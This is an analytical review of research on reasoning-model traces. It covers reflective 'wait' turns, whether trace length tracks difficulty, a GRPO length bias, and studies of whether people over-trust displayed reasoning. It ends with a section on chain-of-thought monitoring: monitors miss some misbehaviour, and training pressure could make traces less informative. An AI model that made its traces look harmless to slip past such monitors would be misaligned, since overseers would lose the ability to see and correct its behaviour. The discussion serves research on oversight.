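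The confident traces had 2.0 reflective turns per 100 paragraphs, and the less confident traces had 4.5. If the traces in both groups were equally long, about three quarters of all turns would be in the less confident group.

This is good evidence that reflective turns are related to uncertainty. If R1 wrote them only for show, they should be just as common when its answer never wavered. But these figures don't support the abstract's claim that the turns appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. The more confident group still had two turns per hundred paragraphs. The less confident group also includes traces in which confidence was steady but below 90%, so not all of its responses involved a change in prediction.

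The link is even weaker when the researchers look at timing. They defined a shift in the probe's prediction as a change of at least 20% in the leading answer from one paragraph to the next, and checked whether a reflective turn came within ten paragraphs. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were about twice as common after such a shift as elsewhere, but its GPQA traces didn't show this pattern. In gpt-oss, the turns tended to come before the shifts, as if writing the words had helped cause the change. Other windows and thresholds gave substantially different results.

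So a reader can learn something about the whole response from a reflective phrase, but much less about the moment at which it appears. This is a problem for the ordinary reading of "aha", which is that the model realises something at that point.

In small models, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found fewer shifts in mathematics traces with higher average entropy, but more in crossword traces. The mathematics result seems to contradict even the link with uncertainty, but entropy measures uncertainty about the next token. A model may be sure of the answer and have many ways to phrase it, or write predictable sentences while heading for an answer it would readily abandon. The probe's confidence is the better measure here because it concerns the answer itself.

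### "Wait" after a planted mistake

The clearest evidence that "wait" can mark a real change in the model comes from an experiment with planted errors. Kou and colleagues took the correct opening steps of solutions and made a copy of each with one arithmetic error. They had OLMo-3 continue both versions and counted how often "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. They ran the test on the base model, which had already learned the word from its training text, and again after zero-RL.

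| Model | "Wait" after an error (%) | "Wait" with no error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1 | 19.9 |
| After zero-RL | 73.7 | 25.4 |

The two versions differ only in the error, so the error caused the difference in how often the models wrote "wait". The base model was already more than twice as likely to write it with the error as without, and the trained model was nearly three times as likely.

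To separate sensitivity to errors from a general fondness for the word, the researchers borrowed a measure from the study of perception:

d′ = z(rate after errors) − z(rate without errors)

The function z converts each rate to a position on a normal curve, and d′ is zero if the word is equally common in both cases. During training, d′ rose from 0.77 to 1.29. The model therefore became better at responding to errors, as well as more likely to write "wait" in general. Kou and colleagues had instead predicted that the word would lose its connection to errors as it became more common.

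How much a reader can infer from one "wait" depends on how common mistakes are. If a share e of steps contain an error, the chance that a "wait" from the trained model follows one is

0.737e / (0.737e + 0.254(1 − e))

In the experiment, half the openings contained an error, and 74% of the word's appearances followed an error. If one step in twenty contained an error, that share would be only 13%. So a model can produce the word quite reliably after mistakes, even if most of the word's appearances follow correct steps.

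The test covers one kind of error in one series of models. An inserted error may also be easier for a model to detect than one that follows from its own misunderstanding, because the model would not have written the inserted error itself. The experiment records only whether the word appears, not whether the model then corrects the number.

Kou and colleagues tested how "Wait," affects what a model does next by inserting it after correct steps and comparing it with the neutral "Next,". According to a language model used as a judge, the trained model revised the correct step in 20.8% of cases after "Wait," and 5.5% after "Next,". But the judge's ratings agreed poorly with those of human annotators. A simpler measure, whether the model restated a number with a different value, showed no difference between the two words, and this measure failed its accuracy check. The researchers call the test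 inconclusive.

### How a useful warning can go with worse answers

In one set of models, "wait" appears in response to mistakes, while in others, shifts come with lower accuracy. Both can be true of the same model, even if its reflection helps.

Suppose a model makes a mistake in 40% of its attempts at a problem, and an uncorrected mistake always leads to a wrong answer. It writes "wait" 73.7% of the time after a mistake and 25.4% of the time otherwise, the rates found for the trained OLMo-3 model. Suppose also that when it writes "wait" after a mistake, it fixes the mistake one time in three, and that it never spoils a correct attempt. Only the two rates for "wait" are real; the other numbers are invented.

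| | Share of attempts (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| With "wait" | 45 | 56 |
| Without "wait" | 55 | 81 |
| All attempts | 100 | 70 |

The attempts with "wait" are 25 points less accurate than the others. But without any corrections the model would have got 60% right, so reconsidering raised its accuracy by 10 points. If it had never fixed anything, the attempts with "wait" would still be less accurate than the others, by a wider margin. Comparing attempts with and without the word therefore can't show whether reconsidering helped, even when every attempt is at the same problem.

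The critics' case is weaker here because a single wrong number made "wait" far more likely in OLMo-3. That makes it hard to dismiss the word's meaning there as the coincidence that Kambhampati and colleagues suspect. Although the model has no lasting state apart from its text, its internal activity must still differ between the correct and faulty versions for "wait" to become more likely.

The error test doesn't show that models have aha moments. An insight, in the ordinary sense, is a new way of seeing a problem that leads to a solution, and the test detects only that a model has noticed something may be wrong. R1-Zero's reflective responses were not consistently better than its other responses, and models sometimes ignored their own correct checks. None of these experiments gives much support to DeepSeek's statement that reflection significantly enhances R1-Zero's reasoning.

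Reflection might have helped R1-Zero earlier, during training. Liu and colleagues allow that it may improve exploration by leading a model to try approaches it would otherwise have missed. Reinforcement learning could then make the model more likely to start with the approaches that succeeded, so the finished model would need reflection less. That would fit Gandhi and colleagues' finding that Llama learned Countdown much better after they had taught it to backtrack. It would also mean that tests on a finished model underestimate what reflection contributed.

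## Whether a longer trace means more effort or a harder problem

DeepSeek's researchers also drew conclusions from the length of R1-Zero's responses, and described its growth during training as more "thinking time".

In one sense a longer trace is more effort by definition, because a model runs once for each token. It does at least ten times as much computation for 10,000 tokens as for 1,000. But the amount of computation a model does can differ from the amount a problem needs. A program stuck in a loop, for example, does a great deal of computation without making progress. Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that people confuse the two amounts largely because AI companies charge by the token.

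Researchers have proposed that length might track four other things:

- the number of steps a standard algorithm needs to solve the problem
- the time people take to solve it
- the model's uncertainty about its answer
- the distance between the problem and the model's training data

A model can easily produce a long trace for a simple problem. For example, a person can cross an empty room without thinking, but a model trained only on mazes may produce a long trace for the same task because its training data included no open floors.

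### Length on familiar mazes

Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, tested the small model trained on half a million Wilson mazes and their A* search logs. They measured a maze's difficulty by the number of operations A* performs on it, so a model that follows the algorithm should write longer traces for harder mazes.

Valmeekam and colleagues, who include the same researchers, report how closely the lengths matched, using two measures that are 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. Pearson's correlation measures how close the points on a chart lie to a straight line. Spearman's correlation uses only the order, so it is high when harder mazes usually get longer traces.

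| Model and test mazes | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson model, Wilson mazes | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Wilson model, Searchformer-style mazes | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Wilson model, all five types of maze | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Searchformer-style model, all five types of maze | 0.20 | 0.51 |

A few traces that ran on to the token limit could explain why the two figures for familiar mazes differ so much. Suppose the A* logs average 2,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,300. Suppose also that the model's trace is exactly the right length on 99% of mazes and runs to the limit of about 32,000 tokens on the other 1%, regardless of difficulty. Pearson's correlation is then about 0.40 and Spearman's about 0.98, the same as the real figures. In that case, the model nearly always wrote a trace of the right length, and a few failures lowered the Pearson correlation.

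Valmeekam and colleagues seem too dismissive in suggesting that the match on Wilson mazes may be an artifact of the training data. The test mazes were new, and the model produced a valid trace and then a correct path on about 78% of them. To pass the checker, a trace has to open and close a connected series of cells from that maze's start to its goal. The model couldn't have recalled such a trace from another maze, so it must have carried out something like the search as it wrote. Trace length rose with difficulty on these mazes because the model was following the search procedure.

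It's also true that the skill was narrow, as the other rows of the table suggest.

### Unfamiliar mazes and empty grids

The correlation disappeared on Searchformer-style mazes, but the Wilson model solved none of the 1,000 test mazes of this type, so every trace length there comes from a failed attempt. A model that can't search these mazes isn't running a search whose length could match that of A*. The result shows that trace length stops being informative when the model can't solve the problem, but not whether it is informative on unfamiliar problems the model can solve.

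The Wilson model's pooled figures have the same weakness, since it couldn't solve two of the five types. The Searchformer-style model is a better test because it solved between 20% and 62% of every type. Its rank correlation was 0.51, which is moderate, although Valmeekam and colleagues describe the pooled results for both models as showing "no real correlation". A correlation of that size would be of little use for judging a single maze but would help to sort a large collection of them.

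Palod and colleagues also gave the Wilson model 100 grids with no walls, and it solved five. On some of the easiest grids, it kept generating tokens until it reached its limit, without producing a path.

A person would find these grids trivial, but A* can need many steps to solve them. A* chooses which cell to explore next using a sum called f, and on an empty grid f is the same for every cell in the rectangle between start and goal. If the start is at (0, 0) and the goal at (10, 10), all 121 cells in the rectangle have f = 20. Depending on how the program breaks ties, it might explore only the 21 cells of one path or nearly all 121. So an empty grid isn't always easy by Palod and colleagues' measure. This doesn't undermine their conclusion, because they compared the model's traces with the actual A* logs and found very little correlation.

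Valmeekam and colleagues also conclude that a trace's length depends on how far the problem is from the training data. They connect this to the idea that a trace is a learned addition to the prompt. If the added text works by making a problem more like familiar ones, a problem further from the training data might need more of it.

The evidence for this is weaker, because neither paper measures distance as a number or correlates it with length. Both show that length stops tracking A* on unfamiliar mazes, but not that length grows with unfamiliarity. The traces may instead be long because a model that has gone wrong never reaches the point at which it learned to stop. Successful attempts at unfamiliar problems would help distinguish the two explanations. Their traces should also be unusually long if the added-text account is right, whereas a failure to reach the stopping point would produce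 long traces mainly in failed attempts.

Palod and colleagues also warn that shortening traces to make models more efficient may rest on a flawed premise, but this doesn't follow from their results. Generating tokens takes time and money whatever the tokens reflect, and Zhao and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy on MATH with traces a third shorter. The premise would be flawed only if a developer assumed that a shorter trace means an easier problem or a cleverer model.

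### How training can lengthen wrong answers

Outcome-based rewards can indirectly train a model to write longer traces on harder problems, though they don't explicitly reward this. If a model solves hard problems only when it writes a lot, training will reinforce long traces on those problems. But Liu and colleagues found that GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, can also lengthen responses for a reason unrelated to solving problems.

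GRPO divides each response's score A by the number of tokens L in the response:

push on each token = A / L

Suppose two wrong responses both score −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. Training pushes against each token with a strength of 0.01 in the short response and 0.001 in the long one. Over many updates, training suppresses short wrong responses more than long ones, so the wrong responses that remain tend to be long. Among correct responses, short ones get a stronger push in their favour, which encourages brevity.

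The bias therefore acts in opposite directions, and its total effect depends on the mixture. It weakens the idea that length shows care, because it makes a model produce its longest outputs where it fails.

Liu and colleagues removed the bias by dividing every score by the same constant, whatever the response's length. They also stopped dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which had given extra weight to questions that were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. They call the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with each version and tested it on five sets of math questions.

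Responses grew along with the reward under both versions, but only with ordinary GRPO did they keep growing after the reward began to level off. The corrected version also made wrong answers much shorter on the test questions while maintaining accuracy. So part of the growth accompanied better performance, and part was a side effect of the division.

This weakens the inference that R1-Zero's longer responses reflect better reasoning, but the experiment can't show how much of the added length the bias caused. R1-Zero is several hundred times larger than the model in the experiment, and its accuracy rose a great deal while its responses lengthened.

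Attempts to reproduce R1-Zero with other software don't settle the matter either. Liu and colleagues examined five popular open-source implementations of PPO, a related algorithm, and found that all five divided by response length, even though PPO's definition doesn't include that step. Two of them came from SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, projects that had reported the same growth as DeepSeek. Because they shared a flaw that makes responses longer, their results aren't independent confirmation that long reasoning emerges from reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues saw how this could mislead people when they trained a Llama model that had received extra mathematical pretraining. Its accuracy and response length rose together under ordinary GRPO, but they attribute much of the added length to the bias.

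### People and models on the same problems

The best evidence that trace length tracks problem difficulty comes from a comparison with people. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (PNAS, 2025), Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT gave volunteers and reasoning models the same problems. They timed the people but counted the models' tokens, because a model's running time depends on the hardware.

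According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took people and models the least effort of the seven types of problem. Both spent the most effort on the ARC challenge, in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid.

For DeepSeek-R1, the average correlation between token count and human response time was 0.57 within a type of problem and 0.97 across types. A linear fit with a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation (0.57² ≈ 0.32), so when two problems are of the same type, people can easily be faster on the one with the longer trace. The correlation across types is much stronger, but it rests on only seven averages, and with so few points, one type that takes far more tokens and time than the others can raise it considerably.

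Types of problem also differ in ways unrelated to reasoning. Some of the questions are short stories about causes, which take longer to read than a sum. If reading counts towards a person's response time, and a model writes more about a longer question, response time and trace length will correlate across types even if neither reflects difficulty. The correlation within a type is lower, but it is better evidence because it is less affected by this problem.

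A similar relationship appears in a task with no algorithm. In *AI reasoning effort predicts human decision time in content moderation* (2025), people and models saw pairs of invented social media posts and chose which was more likely to break a hate speech policy. In all three leading models tested, trace length predicted how long people took to decide. That would make sense if both people and models spend longer on close calls.

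De Varda and Fedorenko conclude that reasoning models resemble people in how much effort thinking takes. They don't claim that the traces show how the models think. De Varda told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the real computation probably doesn't take place in language.

That puts them closer to Kambhampati on the meaning of the words than their title suggests. A trace could be longer for harder problems even if nobody could understand it. The program that stores Catalan numbers with 10 added to each would still write a longer list when asked for a later number. So even strong evidence about length doesn't support taking the text at face value.

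### The argument in PNAS

Three letters in the same journal criticised the comparison in 2026, objecting to different steps of the argument. De Varda and colleagues answered each letter.

Dujmović's letter uses an analogy between a bird and a car to argue that two systems can behave alike without working alike. Both take longer to cover longer distances, but studying a car's engine wouldn't teach us how a bird's wings work. De Varda and colleagues replied that the similarity is at what cognitive scientists call the rational level, which concerns the demands of a problem and how a system allocates its resources to meet them. Their defence is reasonable, but they did not claim that people and models go through the same steps, which would be the most interesting sense in which a model might think like a person.

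In a letter, Hu questioned whether the traces are faithful, since the tokens might influence what the model writes next without representing its computation. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace's length can predict how much effort a problem takes people even if the trace isn't faithful. Psychologists likewise use what people say while solving problems without assuming that it faithfully records their thinking.

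Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) argue in the third letter, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, that if trace length reflects real work, changing it should change the results. They ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on six of the original tasks with no trace and at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Accuracy hardly changed in five of the six tasks. The model also wrote about as many tokens to add two-digit numbers as to add single digits, although people took longer on the two-digit sums.

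Vankov and colleagues' result is good evidence that the model didn't need its trace on most of these tasks. The trace's length therefore can't measure the work required to get the answer. The result fits what Yu and colleagues found on puzzles, where by the end of training a model's answers often depended very little on its trace.

It is weaker evidence against the correlation with human difficulty. Trace length could indicate how hard a problem is without affecting accuracy. Forcing somebody to spend a minute on 2 + 2 wouldn't make the answer more accurate, yet psychologists can still learn about difficulty from how long people take when left alone. And if the problems were easy enough for the model to answer directly, its accuracy had little room to change.

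Vankov and colleagues suggest that models write more about hard problems because their training examples did. This is plausible for a model that learned from worked solutions, since harder problems usually have longer solutions. But it also predicts that when one model imitates another's traces, the length of its traces should match human response times as well as the original's did. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, describe earlier work that found a weaker match. Models fine-tuned on the output of reasoning models still wrote long traces, but their average correlation with human response times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the original models. So copying long solutions may contribute to the original correlation, but it isn't enough to explain it.

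### What an effort setting changes

Hu and Wang tested whether the match with people depends on how much effort a model is told to make. Hu appears to have written the earlier letter. They ran two gpt-oss models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, at the low, medium and high effort settings. They used six of the seven types of problem, leaving out the ARC puzzles, which may depend more on vision than on language.

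The number of tokens correlated with human response times in every combination of model, task and setting, with correlations ranging from 0.24 to 0.91. Across problem types, the correlation was about 0.89 at all three settings. Although Hu wrote to PNAS as a critic, these results largely support de Varda and colleagues' finding.

Hu and Wang mainly conclude that the match doesn't depend on the effort setting, but their data support this less well than it may seem. Their Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, ranged from 0.41 to 0.43. By the convention they follow, a value counts as even moderate evidence of no effect only below 0.33. More seriously, the settings barely changed the length of the traces. On arithmetic, the average number of tokens was almost the same at high effort as at low. Hu and Wang themselves write that a stable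 correlation is uninformative if the setting fails to change the length.

They interpret the setting as an upper limit, with training determining how many tokens the model actually uses on each problem. The setting would have no effect if the model never reached that limit, but also if the setting didn't work on these problems, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

Their results on arithmetic are more useful. They compared easier and harder versions of the same kind of sum, such as adding two numbers or three, with or without carrying. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models produced more tokens on average for the harder version. Because the traces were so similar at the three settings, this is closer to 16 separate comparisons than to 48. People were reliably slower on sums with carrying when the problem was written in digits, but not when it was written in words. The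 larger model showed the same difference, but the smaller one didn't show it clearly.

This is hard to explain if a model writes a standard amount of text for every sum. It also qualifies Vankov and colleagues' finding about two-digit addition, which came from 12 problems. A difference can be in the same direction in models as in people but much smaller. Direction matters most for whether length tracks difficulty, but size also matters for the claim that thinking takes similar effort in models and people.

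Effort settings clearly change the length in some other models. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, researchers gave models decisions presented in a way that steered them towards one option, for instance by making it the default. The estimated cost of running GPT-5 rose nearly 30-fold from minimal to low effort, and more than 100-fold from minimal to medium. The ratios are so large partly because the model produces very little text at the minimal setting. Still, the setting does control how much GPT-5 writes, and more effort could also make the strongest models less sensitive to the nudges. Hu and Wang's result may therefore apply more to gpt-oss on short problems than to reasoning models in general.

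In the same experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much to run when there was a default option as when there wasn't. The researchers suggest that it may have used the extra tokens to evaluate the nudge. If so, the length of its trace depended on how the choice was presented as well as how hard it was.

### Larger models and other kinds of difficulty

A stronger model doesn't necessarily match the length of its traces to the work a problem requires. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a test in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote far more tokens to square a number than to add numbers and then square the result. The second task includes squaring, so it can hardly need less computation. The researchers blame training examples that people assemble without any rule for how long a solution should be.

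This is compatible with de Varda and colleagues' results for the same model. With a correlation of 0.57, many pairs of problems can still be in the wrong order, and the pair in the squaring test is one of them.

In *m2sv*, Shin, Buriek and Molybog (2026) tested newer models on a visual task. The solver sees a map of a road junction and a street-level photograph taken there, and has to decide which way the camera was facing. They sorted 200 of these problems into easy, medium and hard by how long people typically took. Gemini 3 Pro wrote more at each step up in difficulty. Qwen3-VL-235B did so less consistently, and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B showed no clear trend.

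Gemini 3 Pro wrote more on harder problems, yet its accuracy fell from 82% on the easy ones to 65% on the medium ones and 50% on the hard ones. The extra text may have stopped accuracy from falling further, but a long trace was a sign that the answer was less likely to be right.

Shin and colleagues then trained the eight-billion-parameter model for the task, first by fine-tuning it on traces from Gemini 2.5 Pro that had led to correct answers, then with reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose from 34.3% to 39.8% after fine-tuning and to 43.9% after reinforcement learning, while its traces became much shorter and almost the same length at every level of difficulty. A model can therefore improve without learning to write more about harder problems. The result also casts doubt on Hu and Wang's view that reinforcement learning makes a model allocate tokens much as a person allocates effort,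 because here it didn't restore the link between length and difficulty. However, the fine-tuning examples all followed a fixed format, which may have left little variation in length for reinforcement learning to act on.

Shin and colleagues excluded GPT-5 because it often gave only a direct answer, which suggests that they measured the length of the explanation shown to the user, not the hidden trace. If so, the result for Gemini 3 Pro may show that it writes longer explanations for hard problems, and the number of intermediate tokens could follow a different pattern.

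Their task also shows that problems can be hard for models without being hard for people. People took about 15 seconds on three-way junctions whether or not the roads were evenly spaced. Gemini 3 Pro got 59% right when the roads were close to evenly spaced and 73% when two of them formed a straight road. If a model did write longer traces on problems that were harder for it, its trace lengths should match human times poorly on problems like these. A low correlation between trace lengths and human times wouldn't then mean that length was arbitrary.

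### Longer attempts and wrong answers

So far the comparisons have been between different problems. A model can also make several attempts at one problem, and then the difficulty is the same each time. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, separated these comparisons using data from people and five reasoning models. A simplified way to write the distinction is

log L = dᵢ + b × w

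Here L is the number of tokens a model writes or the time a person takes, dᵢ is the typical number of tokens or amount of time for problem i, and w is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. All five models wrote more on harder problems and people took longer, which agrees with de Varda and colleagues. But b had opposite signs for models and people. A model tended to write more when it got a problem wrong than when it got the same problem right, whereas people spent less time on the problems they got wrong.

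Despite the similarity reported in PNAS, people and models differ when they get an answer wrong. A person has often given up or guessed, while a model tends to carry on. A user who takes a long trace as a sign of care therefore has the relationship backwards, at least when comparing attempts at the same problem.

A simple example shows how much a reader could learn. The numbers are invented. Suppose that a model gets a problem right in 70% of its attempts, and that 50% of wrong attempts but only 20% of right ones run past 10,000 tokens. The chance that a long attempt is right is

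(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.48

For a short attempt, it is about 0.79. Length would be a useful warning here, although nearly half of the long attempts would still be right.

The natural explanation is that a model that hasn't found a convincing answer keeps trying and is also more likely to end up wrong. Wang's result supports this only indirectly, because it relates length to errors without measuring how sure the model was. The GRPO bias makes wrong responses longer, so it would produce the same pattern without any uncertainty. If the bias is responsible in some models, length could become a weaker warning of error when developers correct their algorithms, as it partly did when Liu and colleagues shortened their model's wrong answers.

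Length can't be a precise measure of uncertainty, because models often keep writing after their answer is predictable. Boppana and colleagues stopped traces once their probe predicted the answer with high confidence, which cut up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy.

### What a difference in length can tell a reader

Comparing trace lengths is safest when one model is given many problems of a familiar kind. A single long trace is much harder to interpret, because the problem could be hard or unfamiliar, the attempt could be failing, or the model could be wordy.

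| Comparison | What the longer trace suggests | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Many familiar problems, one model | The problems with longer traces are harder on average, often for people as well | Individual pairs can be in the wrong order, as with R1 and squaring |
| Two attempts by one model at the same problem | The longer attempt is more likely to be wrong | The pattern may depend on how developers trained the model |
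| A familiar and an unfamiliar kind of problem | The model may have lost its way | In the maze tests, long traces on empty grids didn't follow the A* count |
| Two models on the same problem | Very little | Fine-tuning can make traces short and uniform while accuracy rises |
| One model before and after reinforcement learning | Better performance, a side effect of the algorithm, or both | GRPO can keep lengthening responses after the reward levels off |

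## Whether people should rely on what the trace says

A researcher with thousands of traces can learn something from their length or from how often "wait" follows a mistake. Most users see a single trace, or a summary of it, next to an answer they have to accept or reject. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that treating this text as thinking leads these users to trust wrong answers.

### Judging answers that people can't check

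The most direct test comes from their own group. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited 125 high school graduates online and gave each of them eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants had studied these subjects, but few could solve problems this hard. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants judged whether each of R1's answers was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

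Everyone saw the question and R1's answer. The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups of 25, which differed in what else they saw.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Share of accepted answers that were wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 47.3 |
| R1's raw trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 41.9 |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 43.6 |
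| An argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0 | 58.0 | 43.9 |
| Arguments for and against it, written afterwards | 67.7 | 46.9 | 40.9 |

Seeing the trace made people accept more of the right answers, but not more of the wrong ones. They accepted 54.0% of wrong answers with the trace, 54.2% without it, and slightly fewer with a summary. These results don't support the abstract's claim that traces made people accept more answers "regardless of their correctness", or the position paper's claim that users became more likely to accept wrong answers than when they saw the answer alone.

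The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Because each person saw as many right answers as wrong ones, it can be calculated from the first two columns:

false trust = W / (R + W)

False trust is W / (R + W), where R is the share of right answers that people accepted and W is the share of wrong answers they accepted. With the trace, it was 54.0 / (75.0 + 54.0), or 41.9%. With the answer alone, it was 47.3%, the highest of the five groups. The paper attributes that figure to the participants' limited knowledge, but participants in every group had limited knowledge.

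Showing the trace therefore reduced false trust by the study's measure. This is weak evidence, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 14 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a real 10-point increase in false trust. The apparent advantage of seeing arguments on both sides also falls within that margin.

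The critics worry most about people who can't check an answer. When participants said they couldn't solve a problem, they judged 58.9% of answers correctly with the trace, 56.7% with the two-sided arguments, and 46.7% with the answer alone. These subgroups are smaller still, however.

Another result fits the charge of false confidence better. After each problem, Palod and colleagues asked people whether the trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. When people called the trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they didn't. But the researchers couldn't control who found a trace helpful, and someone who already believes an answer may be more inclined to call its trace helpful.

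### Other studies of displayed reasoning

Other researchers have found clearer signs of harm, mostly with explanations rather than raw traces. *AI Knows Best?*, a 2025 paper on tutoring decisions, found that when the AI's suggestion was wrong, people were significantly more likely to make the wrong decision if they also saw written reasoning. With that reasoning, tutors made the wrong decision in 75% of these cases, and people recruited from the general public did so in 80%.

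*Explaining Too Much?* tests something closer to the critics' claim because it includes the lengthy raw output of an open-weight reasoning model. People who saw the full traces performed worse than people who saw only the answer. Summaries left performance unchanged but raised trust. Participants in every condition greatly overestimated how well they had done, so the overconfidence didn't depend on seeing a trace.

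Answers can mislead people even when they come without an explanation. The participants who saw only R1's answers still accepted more than half of the wrong ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that showing people a model's two leading answers to questions on which it had low confidence led them to adopt wrong answers more often than not. So hiding every trace would leave much of the problem in place.

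### Traces that train models well and read badly

The critique also relies on a study of how readable traces are, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025). The study fine-tuned four small models to answer questions about dates and events in people's lives, and compared four kinds of training text: R1's raw traces, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, and short traces that a program assembled from the relevant facts. Training on R1's raw traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, while the program's verifiably correct traces were among the least effective.

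The researchers then had 100 people rate the texts, with 25 people for each kind. Each person read five examples and rated statements such as "I understood the reasoning followed by the model" from 1 to 5. R1's traces averaged about 3.4 across these statements, and the program's traces scored between 4.6 and 4.9. Readers rated the task's mental demand at 4.65 for R1's traces and 2.31 for the program's.

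The result is good evidence that the best training text needn't be the easiest to read, but weaker evidence that R1's traces lack meaning. The traces scored 3.4, which is above the midpoint of the scale, so readers leaned towards saying they could follow them. Readers also gave the summaries, each under 100 words, scores of 4.2 to 4.6. If a short summary of a trace makes sense to people, the trace probably contained something to summarise. Its length and wandering style may account for much of the low score, and a mathematician's rough notes would probably score badly too.

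One of the ratings, "faithfulness", covers whether the trace had gaps and whether it agreed with the facts supplied. Readers could not tell whether the trace reflected the model's computation. The model could have ignored a trace that people rated highly or used every line of one they rated badly.

### The word or the text

Neither study tests the effect of the word "thinking". Palod and colleagues used only one heading for the text, "AI reasoning", and Bhambri and colleagues told all their readers that the text explained how the model had arrived at its answer. To isolate the word's effect, researchers would have to show everyone the same trace, labeled "thinking" for some people and "intermediate tokens" for others, and compare how many wrong answers each group accepted.

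Some studies have varied the wording used for whole systems. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, 2024) gave 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, with or without humanlike terms. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in humanlike terms, and the type of product seemed to matter more than the wording. *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) found in two preregistered studies that people preferred a system called an "algorithm" to one called a "chatbot". If "chatbot" sounds more human, this is the opposite of what the critics would expect.

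Wording can still affect how people judge a chatbot. Göldi and Rietsche varied the phrasing of a chatbot's displayed reasoning in three studies with 280 people. Presenting the reasoning as what the system believed, rather than what it knew, made people more likely to feel that the chatbot had met their expectations. But this doesn't necessarily mean that they were misled, and the studies changed the wording of the reasoning, not its label.

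*Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a "thinking" display. Participants asked a chatbot for help with a habit or a difficult feeling. Before the advice appeared, some saw a pane with a short statement about expertise, such as "I aim to provide the user with expert guidance", others saw a statement about emotional support, and the rest saw nothing. The researchers generated the advice with the same prompt for all three groups. People found the chatbot warmer when the statement was about emotional support, and more competent and trustworthy when it was about expertise. They found it less engaging when there was no statement.

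This shows that a few sentences of supposed thinking can change how people see a system even when it produces its advice in the same way. But none of these studies compares "thinking" with a neutral name for the same trace, so the claim that the label itself does harm remains untested.

### The case for monitoring traces

Developers run automated monitors that read a model's trace and flag signs of unwanted behaviour. Kambhampati and colleagues call it "unwise" to depend on traces for this in safety-critical work until there is more than circumstantial evidence that traces correspond to the model's computation. They recommend having a third party verify the model's answers and decisions.

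Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) defend monitoring traces in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The paper has about forty authors, many of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They accept that traces are incomplete and that monitoring misses some misbehaviour, but argue that a trace "does not need to completely represent the actual reasoning process" to be useful.

They give two reasons why a trace might reveal what a model is doing. One is necessity, since a model can't complete a long enough chain of dependent steps without writing down some of the results. The other is propensity, a model's tendency to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. Propensity is less dependable, because a change in training could remove it without making the model less capable.

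The argument from necessity establishes only that hard tasks require some information in the text, not that people can read it. Korbak and colleagues think people usually can, because models learn to use language from human writing. The critics accept that this might happen but regard it as a coincidence that nobody should rely on. The arithmetic experiments support the claim that hard tasks require information in the text, since small models trained on swapped solutions failed at problems with 20 operations. They can't establish that people can read that information in a commercial model's trace.

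The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Korbak and colleagues warn that monitoring could create "a false sense of safety", because a harmless-looking trace isn't strong evidence that a model is safe. They recommend monitoring only alongside other methods. They take no position on whether companies should show traces to users, because showing them could push developers to make the text look respectable, which might make it less informative.

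### Evidence and testimony

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two ways of relying on a trace. People can treat it as testimony, which means believing its account of how the model reached its answer, or as evidence, which means using it to predict something whether or not that account is true. For example, a cough is evidence of an infection even though it doesn't state anything.

The program that stored Catalan numbers with 10 added to each shows the difference between testimony and evidence. Someone who takes its list as testimony will get every number wrong, but someone who has watched a few runs can use the list as evidence and predict the program's answer every time by subtracting 10 from the last number.

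A true account can also be useless as evidence. If a model wrote "I will work through this carefully" in every trace, and always did so, the sentence would be true, but a monitor couldn't use it to learn how one run differed from another.

For a trace to be evidence about a behaviour B, it must contain information about B that the question Q doesn't already provide. In the notation of information theory,

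I(B; trace | Q) > 0

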